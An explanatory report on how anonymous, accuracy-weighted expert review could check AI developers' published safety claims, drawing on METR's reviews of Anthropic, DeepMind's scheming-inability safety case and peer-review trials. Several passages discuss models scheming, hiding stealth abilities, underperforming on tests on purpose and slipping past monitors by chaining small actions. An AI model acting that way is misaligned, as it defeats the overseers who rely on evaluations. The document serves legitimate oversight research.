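# Designing credible anonymous expert review of AI developers' safety claims

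## What developers claim about safety and who checks it now

Anonymous expert review is a proposed way to check the safety claims that AI developers publish about their own models. A safety claim is a statement that a model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. Qualified experts would rate these claims, anonymously if they preferred, and ratings from experts who had been accurate in the past would count for more. No complete system of this kind seems to be running. The AI field has some of the pieces, such as contracted evaluators, expert panels and scored rankings. Most knowledge of the other pieces comes from peer review, bug bounties, prediction markets and academic rating sites.

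### A claim about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. Models had by then maxed out most of the company's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

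METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw the questions behind that sentence and described them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest extra tooling. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

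Anyone could have learned about the five initial answers from a separate Anthropic document. The coarse scale and the missing answer became known only because Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and even METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR still agreed with the claim, based on its tests of the model and months of public use with no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. The claim was therefore likely true, but readers who had only the published report had a weak case for believing it.

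Some gaps cannot be found from public information. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws its figures from a later disclosure by Anthropic. Before that disclosure, outside experts could not have detected the gap, and no scheme for rating published claims would have caught it.

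### Where developers make their claims

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". A safety framework is a standing company policy that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks and justifies why that keeps them acceptable (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

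A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument may be that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Outside reviewers have examined a safety case from Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. Claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four subclaims, two of which use the weaker wording "somewhat unlikely".

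Numbering the steps helps a reviewer point to the weak one, but it doesn't settle what "somewhat unlikely" means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, and outside experts can offer only judgement for now.

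### Who checks them

Evaluators under contract do much of the current checking of developers' safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as any paying user. Those with more access worked under one-off contracts with confidential terms, some depended on the developer for money as well as access, and system cards sometimes left out their names. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also tested models before release, with developers taking part voluntarily, and found problems that the developers then fixed.

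METR's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case, because METR publishes the terms. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage risk. For the Opus 4.6 review it signed a nondisclosure agreement, and METR reported that Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid from the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days of access to the model; Anthropic could edit the summary. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked under the older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication, and the reviewers had only the internal report to work from.

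With deeper access, METR reached a sharper verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other AI developers. Readers therefore can't retrace METR's reasoning, and in effect have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

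Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and by METR's own account some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement. METR's record is evidence that it doesn't simply approve developers' claims. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside Anthropic. But Anthropic still controls METR's access, and careful work can't answer doubts about METR's social ties.

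The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, picks reviewers without asking the companies. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven named experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies from A to F. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Panellists graded the domains they knew and weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and Mistral the lowest, an F. The institute keeps each panellist's grades confidential and concedes that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. One indicator credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company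 that rejects that policy can fairly complain that its grade partly reflects its political views.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, had its own researchers, Stelling and colleagues, score twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They published the reasoning for all 780 scores. Anthropic got 34% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate the framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, and the team discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which placed third. The team scored what each company commits to on paper, whether or not the commitment is any good. The choice of what to score can greatly change the results. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while a rival tracker, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of practices and gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Both sets of scores can be right because they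 measure different things.

Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at the auditing group AVERI, want regular audits instead: outside experts with deep, secure access would verify a developer's safety and security claims and test its practices against standards. They propose four assurance levels:

- Level 1 takes weeks to a few months and covers one system, with some unpublished information.
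- Level 2 takes months at least and adds internal records and interviews across the company.
- Level 3 is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models.
- Level 4 is continuous and meant to detect active deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so any audit available soon could catch mistakes but would be less likely to catch a lie. Several authors come from organisations that would presumably do the auditing, including METR.

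| Check | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who is named | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluators | The developer | Usually what any user sees; a few get more | Sometimes nobody | The developer has substantial influence |
| Government institutes | The institute and a willing developer | Models before release; in some pilots, internal documents | The institute | Varies with terms that are rarely public |
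| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic engages METR | From the internal report alone to extensive unpublished data | METR, sometimes individuals | Anthropic, by veto in earlier reviews and by redaction in November |
| Future of Life Institute index | The institute | Public evidence and company survey answers | All seven panellists, but not their grades | The institute |
| SaferAI scoring, by Stelling and colleagues | SaferAI | Published frameworks only | The authors | SaferAI |
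| Proposed audits, by Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor | Depends on the level, up to full access | Accredited auditors | Auditor and developer publish a summary or redacted version |

Two legal regimes give the documents some force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply theirs to the EU AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The newest commitments on outside evaluators are less binding. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments make this mandatory.

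### Many reviewers, weighted by accuracy

In all of these arrangements, either the developer gives the reviewer access or one organisation picks a small group. The proposal is to widen the group and give more accurate reviewers more influence. An operator, the body that runs the system, would turn a developer's statement into claims that people can rate. An issuer would check applicants' qualifications and give them a credential proving those qualifications. Reviewers would rate the claims and file objections under their own name or a pseudonym, a lasting false name that links their reviews to each other but not to them. The operator would then combine the ratings, giving each reviewer a reputation weight, which is a share of influence that depends on past accuracy.

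A developer is unlikely to open its internal logs to someone it can't identify, so anonymous reviewers would mostly work from published material, including whatever embedded evaluators manage to make public. They could still find serious problems that way. In its updated review of the Opus 4.6 claim, METR listed four issues as significant, and a few dozen competent outsiders could have raised three of them within days of publication, without seeing private documents. Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields. It had treated ruling out full automation as enough, though partial automation could also speed up AI progress dramatically. And it had trusted employees to judge AI's effect on their own work, though earlier METR research gave reason to doubt such judgments.

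In a sybil attack, one party gains influence by controlling many accounts that look independent. For example, a developer's contractor could acquire thirty reviewer accounts and use them all to endorse the same claim. Collusion is secret coordination among reviewers, or between reviewers and a developer, as when four friends agree to mark down a rival laboratory's claims regardless of the evidence. Retaliation is punishment for an honest review; a developer might drop a critic from its early-access programme after a harsh rating. Herding is when reviewers shift their reviews towards other people's opinions, even without bad intent. For example, a reviewer who doubts a claim might file a milder review than they believe is right after seeing that a famous professor endorsed it.

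The defences conflict. The operator needs each reviewer's ratings linked in one record to weight reviewers by accuracy or notice that four accounts always vote together, but protecting reviewers from retaliation requires keeping those ratings unlinked. In an invented example, 400 experts hold credentials. A single unsigned rating has an anonymity set of 400, meaning that any of them could have written it. A rating under a pseudonym with a two-year record is easier to trace. The record covers only biological weapons claims, which narrows the set to 40 people, and omits every OpenAI model, as a former employee's would, which narrows it to five. It also has a gap during the months when one of those five was on leave, so that person is probably the reviewer.

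Using a fresh pseudonym for every review brings the number back to 400, but then nobody can tell which reviewers are most accurate, or whether ten reviews came from ten people or one. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem because it knows who gave each grade and keeps that information private, so its panellists have to trust the institute. It averages their grades without weighting them by past accuracy.

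Cryptography offers a partial solution. An anonymous credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A reviewer could prove that their accuracy is in the top tenth without showing any past ratings. Even that proof would narrow the reviewer's identity to 40 people in a pool of 400 experts.

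## Turning a developer's statement into claims that can be rated

Reviewers' ratings mean little unless they all rated the same thing. A broad assurance such as "this model cannot cause severe harm" combines a test result, a belief that the test was sound, a guess about how the model behaves outside the test and a view of how much harm is too much. Two experts can give it the same low mark for unrelated reasons. So the operator first has to split the assurance into separate claims.

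### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, that is, to secretly pursue goals its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of what it is and where it is running to exploit its position. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked both, and lacking either would have been enough for the argument.

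Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe their review of the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

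After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, built a model of the system (DeepMind had published none), worked out ways the AI could do serious damage, assessed the test evidence, searched for counter-examples and developed three opposing cases. The reviewers' combined doubts from the solo reading covered many of the problems that the team developed in detail over the later weeks. Members with more experience of AI testing and safety engineering spotted more of them. The solo results are encouraging for a system built on many short reviews, but they come from only six people, who had just studied the same method.

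The main claim is that an unspecified "model X" in an unspecified "deployment Y" "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim isn't limited to harm through scheming, which is mostly what DeepMind's paper discusses, and it is stronger than the abstract's "almost certainly incapable". The paper never defines severe harm. Elsewhere, DeepMind researchers described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to set the threshold. Barrett's team had to set its own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The team also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use inside DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

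DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls well short of the team's own billion-dollar threshold.

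The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they applied, so their complaints about the case's format deserve less weight than the counter-examples.

### Four questions to keep apart

Most of these problems arise when a developer does not separate four questions: what it measured, whether the test was valid, whether the result supports the conclusion, and what would make the claim no longer hold.

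For chemical and biological tests, the *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist (2025) already covers much of what an outsider needs to know about the measurement. A developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, such as whether it gives the exact model version and the number of test questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three gave example questions, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concrete conditions under which the developer would give up its conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, so practice may have improved since.

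An accurate score can still be misleading. OpenAI tested o3 on virology with multiple-choice questions that each had one right answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 scored 44% in that format and o1 scored 35%. A reviewer who only confirmed the 59% would have missed that the easier format may have hidden real progress.

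The same result can support some conclusions better than others. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a rule from educational testing that evaluators should first state exactly what they want to infer from a score, then list the conditions that would make the inference valid. A virology score may be good evidence that a model can fix a laboratory protocol but poor evidence about whether it would help someone build a weapon. Barrett's team found this kind of gap at DeepMind. The stealth tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The same was true of the evidence on situational awareness, where nine of the eleven tests were variations on one problem in which the model had to notice that it needed to change a configuration file.

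DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but it didn't specify a measurable result that would end the claim sooner. This omission is serious because planning and awareness of its surroundings also make a model more useful, so a developer will be working to improve the abilities it has said the model lacks.

### The claim rewritten

Here is one way to turn DeepMind's main claim into statements that reviewers could rate.

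| Part | Ratable statement | What Barrett's team found |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The tested version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on DeepMind's stealth tests and failed its situational-awareness tests. | Moderate support; few and noisy human results |
| Test validity | A model with enough stealth or awareness for sabotage would have done well on those tests and would not have hidden its ability. | Moderate support for the stealth tests, weak for the awareness tests; no proof that the model was not underperforming on purpose |
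| Ability in use | With the tools, memory and permissions that DeepMind staff give it, the model still lacks that stealth or that awareness. | Weak support |
| Harm | Under DeepMind's current oversight, a model lacking either ability could not, by scheming, cause one incident with over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. | Counter-examples; no detailed description of the oversight |
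| Expiry | All of this will hold for four months, unless DeepMind first updates the model, widens its access or sees its test scores jump. | A four-month limit, without measurable triggers |

Different people can now judge different claims. Someone who runs AI tests for a living can judge the scores, while a safety engineer who has never trained a model may be the best judge of the harm statement.

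The rewrite also shows how much power the drafter has. It limits the deployment to DeepMind's own staff and borrows the reviewers' definition of severe harm, and DeepMind might not accept either choice. A hostile operator could draft statements that no developer would defend, and a friendly one could draft statements so narrow that they could not fail review. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered disagreements before finalizing them. An operator should send the developer its draft statements in the same way, set a deadline, and publish the developer's objections next to the final wording. If a developer won't say what it means by "severe", the operator should choose a threshold and say that it did.

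### When reviewers cannot see the evidence

A well-worded statement is still hard to judge without the evidence. In May 2026 four Oxford computer scientists proposed rules for this problem to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). They define a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about how well someone has reduced its risks to society. The assertion must also be liable to inform regulation, standards or purchasing. The definition covers models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It also covers a smaller model if the paper making the claim reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with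 weapons of mass destruction or hacking autonomously.

A bare benchmark score is outside the definition until somebody uses it to argue that a model is safe enough. The paper describes five main types of claim:

| Type | Example | What a reviewer needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
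| Alignment improvement | A training method cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored outputs in training, test pipeline, original model | The scoring model and the pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside attackers found no weapons-related help above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and the reasons for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the model's written principles, rubric, model version | The attempts and the rubric |
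| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

Three of the examples are only percentages. Under the paper's own rule, they would count only if they were used to argue for a release or a safety threshold, so an operator should always present a number together with the conclusion it is meant to support.

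Authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim with its scope, the material needed to check it, the main uncertainties and the level of disclosure the authors request. The scope covers which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with which surrounding components, such as monitors. There are three disclosure tiers:

- **Public:** anyone can get the material and rerun the test. The claim carries full weight.
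- **Controlled:** publication would be risky, so a confidential panel, usually of five to seven people, inspects the material and publishes a short statement on whether it is adequate. The claim carries strong but qualified weight.
- **Restricted:** even confidential review is not feasible. The authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to show that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

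Vishwarupe and colleagues call the restriction on the last tier "right-scaling" and illustrate it with three claims about an invented model. One is that the model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts this but notes, among other things, that the AI judge disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample. Another claim, a result on public prompts, needs no panel. The third, that incidents did not worsen over ninety days of monitoring, counts only as context. Vishwarupe and colleagues also make a wording error in the example, writing that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94% when they clearly mean "raises".

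Right-scaling disadvantages claims about biological weapons. The paper's example of restricted evidence is a live test of a model's help with weapons, so some of the claims that most need checking could count for least. The rule is still right for a rating system. A claim that outsiders aren't allowed to check can be true, but a high rating for it would only measure trust in the developer, which independent review is supposed to make unnecessary.

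The proposal would govern papers submitted to NeurIPS, not system cards or risk reports. An operator could use its inventory and tiers but would not have the conference's power to reject a paper. Some claims rest on evidence that the operator's anonymous reviewers cannot see, as with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. The operator should label ratings of those claims as judgements of the published reasoning only.

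### How deep the check went

Reviewers with the same access can still do very different amounts of work. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, want researchers to record the checks they already do when they read, cite or reuse a paper, each tied to a specific claim and version. Their October proposal is for academic research in general. It has eight levels of checking, applied here to DeepMind's case:

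| Level | Example from the DeepMind case |
|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Noting that the case is about scheming |
| 1. Comprehension | Noticing that the main claim omits scheming |
| 2. Claim check | Reading the sources cited for one premise |
| 3. Technical audit | The four-person-month review |
| 4. Running the released material | Running the tests that DeepMind open-sourced |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreating Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by the same procedure |
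| 6. Independent replication | Designing and running new stealth tests |
| 7. Downstream validation | Relying on the case in practice, with success |

Each level supports only a limited statement. At level 2, for example, a reviewer can say only "I checked this component." Zong and Zhang designed the levels so that many shallow endorsements cannot outweigh one detailed audit.

But an operator would be wrong to use the level directly as a weight. Reproducing OpenAI's virology result would have been a level 5 check, and it would have returned 59% for both models, while a level 2 check of the answer format could have revealed the problem. The top level also works poorly for safety, where successful use may only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet. Zong and Zhang concede that one set of levels cannot fit all sciences and would let each field set its own standards of evidence. For safety claims,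 the operator should weight each check by how well it tests the statement being rated, so a reproduction would count heavily for the scores and hardly at all for the harm statement.

### A rating form

The journal eLife already publishes separate verdicts on how significant a paper's findings are and how strong its evidence is, as its editors explain in *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review*, but its choice of words has worked less well. In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, to score invented studies from 0 to 100 based on the phrase describing each one. Only 15% put eLife's six terms for strength of evidence in the intended order, and "convincing" and "solid" got almost identical scores. With a plain five-step scale from "very strong support" to "very weak support",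 67% got the order right, though the shorter scale was easier to get right by chance, which may explain a little of the gap. Since a third of the participants still misordered the plain words, the form should show the whole scale every time.

For each statement, reviewers would answer three questions separately:

- **Support:** How strongly does the evidence support the statement? The answers run from "very strong support" to "very weak support", plus "cannot judge".
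- **Confidence:** What is the chance, in per cent, that a full audit would leave your answer within one step of where it is now?
- **Depth:** Which level of check did you do, on which material, and for how many hours?

Reviewers would also say which findings would change their answer. That helps the developer reply and gives the operator better triggers for the expiry statement.

Suppose one reviewer reads DeepMind's case for half an hour and rates the ability-in-use statement "weak support", with 60% confidence at level 1. Another spends three days recreating the scores and rates the same statement "strong support", with 85% confidence at level 5. A single star rating would average these into a middle score, but the fuller record shows that the second reviewer has good evidence about the scores and may be overreaching on what the model can do in real use. A rating should not get more weight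 just because the reviewer is confident, since that would reward overconfidence. The operator can later compare each reviewer's stated confidence with results, including on statements whose answers it already knows.

### What splitting can hide

Safety engineers have a serious objection to this approach. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize an earlier proposal to write separate safety cases for different stages, such as a model's initial training. They argue that the stages affect one another and that assessing them separately undermines the main strength of a safety case, letting people evaluate the system as a whole.

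DeepMind's case shows how this could happen. A model may lack both stealth and situational awareness when tested alone. Its developer might then place it in software that adds details of the company's systems to its prompts, keeps a memory between sessions and lets it chain many small actions, none of which triggers a monitor. Barrett's team warned that such software can partly supply both abilities. The team also faulted DeepMind for giving no argument that its sub-claims do not interact.

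Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the general point that two well-supported steps do not always make a well-supported chain, because what one study measured may differ from what the next assumes. For example, sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found inventions in answers to more than 17% of queries. Reynolds recommends that evaluators compare the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of neighbouring steps.

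An operator can turn those comparisons into statements too. For DeepMind, one could be "The system that staff use has no memory, tools or information that the tested system lacked." Reviewers would probably reject it quickly, which would put the weak link between the tested system and the one staff use on record, even if every other part scored well.

Splitting claims is still worthwhile. Feakins and colleagues split their own example, first into two hazards and then into development, deployment and what follows. But reviewers should also rate the whole claim after rating the parts, and the operator should not calculate that rating for them. Suppose the whole claim is true exactly when all five of its parts are true, and each part is 90% likely to be true. If the parts fail independently, the whole claim is about 59% likely to be true. If they always fail together, it is 90% likely, and if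 no two ever fail at once, it is 50% likely. The operator cannot tell from the ratings of the parts which case applies.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest asking at that last step whether the argument is coherent, whether its simplifications are true enough for the decision, and whether it agrees with other sources. They tried the approach on two scenarios, one of which reused DeepMind's case for an invented robotics company, but did not test it with real decision-makers. If reviewers rate every part as strongly supported but the whole as weak, the operator has probably missed an interaction between the parts and should ask the reviewers what it is, then add it as a new statement.

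## Deciding who may know a reviewer's name

Once the statements are ready, the operator has to tell prospective reviewers who will learn their names. *The present and future of peer review* distinguishes "transparent review", in which a journal publishes the reports, from "signed reviews", in which authors learn who wrote them. A journal can do either without the other. For safety claims, the operator should always publish the text of the reviews, because nobody can weigh an objection they can't read, but whether to publish the reviewer's name is harder to decide.

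Zong and Zhang propose that a consortium privately check every contributor's identity. Contributors would then choose a public signature, a stable pseudonym, identity escrow (an accountable body holds the name), or delayed disclosure. The table lists three more options.

| Who learns the name | Candour | Accountability | Reputation | Resistance to a court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (public signature) | Low for anyone who depends on the developer | High; anyone can look for conflicts of interest | Public record under a real name | None; there is no secret |
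| The developer | Low; the party with most reason to retaliate knows | The developer can point out conflicts, but the public can't | The operator can keep a record | Low; two parties hold the name |
| The operator only | Good, if reviewers trust the operator | The operator can check conflicts and expel bad reviewers | Full private record | Low; one order could expose everyone |
| A separate escrow body | Good; a leak at the operator reveals no names | The escrow body can investigate complaints | The operator keeps a record by code number | Moderate; the operator has no names, but the escrow body does |
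| Nobody (lasting pseudonym) | Good at first, worse as the record grows | A pseudonym can lose its standing, but its owner may start another | Public record under a false name | High, if nobody keeps names or connection logs |
| Nobody (fresh anonymity for every review) | Highest | Lowest | None, unless cryptography carries it over | Highest, on the same condition |
| Everyone, after a delay | Depends on the reviewer's plans | Arrives late | Public record arrives late | Low; someone must hold the name until then |

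An operator can combine some of these options, for example by giving reviewers lasting pseudonyms while an escrow body holds their names. Delaying disclosure protects fewer reviewers than it seems to. A five-year delay protects a professor who will retire in three years, but it may end just as a doctoral student is looking for work at an AI company.

*Aca 2.0 Q&A* (Poss, Altmeyer et al., 2014) describes how escrow could work in academic publishing. A public body, such as a library or a conference committee, would release reviews under pseudonyms and keep the real names. If researchers petitioned about a group of poor reviews, the body's investigation board would trace the reviewer and ask for a retraction or a clarification, but would never tell the petitioners the reviewer's name. If the body ignored petitions, readers could filter out every review it had released. In the paper's worked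 example, the escrow for one reviewer is a 24-person conference committee, which is too many people to know the name of someone criticising a possible future employer. An operator should choose a body with a few staff and no money from developers.

### Trials of signed review

The experiments on naming reviewers come from medical journals and one AI conference, so their results may not carry over to safety claims. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes a BMJ trial that assigned two reviewers to each of 125 papers. The researchers asked one of the two, chosen at random, to let the paper's authors learn their name. Two editors then scored each review without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named. The British Journal of Psychiatry randomised 408 reviews in a similar way, but only among reviewers who had already agreed to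 sign.

A later BMJ trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), tested the effect of publicity rather than signing. It studied 471 papers under a policy of giving authors their reviewer's name, and about half the reviewers were also told that their signed review might appear online.

At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), authors did not learn who had reviewed their papers. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviewers of the same paper should know each other's names during discussion. The trial covered 632 papers.

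In the table, the figure for the more open arrangement comes first.

| Trial | Willingness to review | Quality (1–5) | Tone (1–5) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, names to authors | 35% v 23% declined | 3.09 v 3.06 | No separate score | 8 points fewer rejections, not significant |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, names to authors | 76% of those asked agreed to take part | 3.35 v 3.14 | 4.51 v 4.27 | 18% v 33% for rejection |
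| BMJ, signed reviews online | 55% declined, both groups together | 3.40 v 3.36 | No separate score | 62% v 57% for acceptance, not significant |
| UAI, names to fellow reviewers | No data | No data | 3.71 v 3.73 | 37% v 36% of papers accepted |

Requiring reviewers to sign seems to make some decline. The 12-point gap in refusals in the first BMJ trial was only just significant, and only nine of the 44 people who declined in the named group gave opposition to open review as their main reason. The 55% refusal rate in the later trial is weaker evidence, because the BMJ had no comparison group for refusals. Still, in a pool of 40 experts on biological weapons, a 12-point rise in refusals would remove about five. Publishing the text of reviews may deter fewer people. In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (2019), Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues examined 18,525 reviews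 at five Elsevier journals and found that publishing reports did not significantly reduce willingness to review. Few reviewers sign when they have a choice. At three PLOS journals, they signed 7.7% of about 451,000 reviews.

Naming reviewers made little difference to the quality of their reviews. At the psychiatry journal, signed reviews scored 0.21 points higher, about half the difference the journal had decided in advance would matter to an editor. The scale measures how thorough and constructive a review is, but not whether it is right. In an earlier study, which the 1999 paper cites, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those whose names went to the authors were no better at finding its errors. The psychiatry journal's signed reviews were slightly more courteous, though signed and unsigned reviews both scored near the polite end of the scale. At UAI, a language model's scores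 for the tone of discussion posts showed no difference.

The reviewers' recommendations are more worrying for a safety operator. Psychiatry reviewers who signed their reviews recommended rejection about half as often as those who didn't. The BMJ results leaned the same way, but chance could explain the differences. The trials can't show whether reviewers who signed were too kind or those who didn't were too harsh. But an AI company can harm a reviewer more than a psychiatry author can, so giving it the names would probably soften ratings at least as much. Authors in the first BMJ trial also rated reviews that urged rejection 0.54 points lower than favourable ones, while editors saw no significant difference. A developer that resents a harsh review can retaliate against the reviewer only if it knows who wrote it.

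The UAI trial supports hiding reviewers' names from one another. On papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score 50% of the time when reviewers saw names and 40% when they didn't. Hiding names didn't make junior reviewers post more. A survey of reviewers at all levels found no significant difference between those who saw names and those who didn't in how comfortable they felt giving their opinions. Twelve of 167 survey respondents had experienced dishonest behaviour linked to reviewers knowing each other's names, nearly always at other venues. In some cases a reviewer had apparently passed fellow reviewers' names to the authors.

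### Anonymous criticism on PubPeer

PubPeer is a website where people can comment on any research paper with a standard identifier. Commenters may sign their names, post anonymously or use a pseudonym the site picks at random from the names of living things. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that, according to the site's creators, about 90% of comments are anonymous. PubPeer cannot check the expertise or conflicts of interest of people it can't identify.

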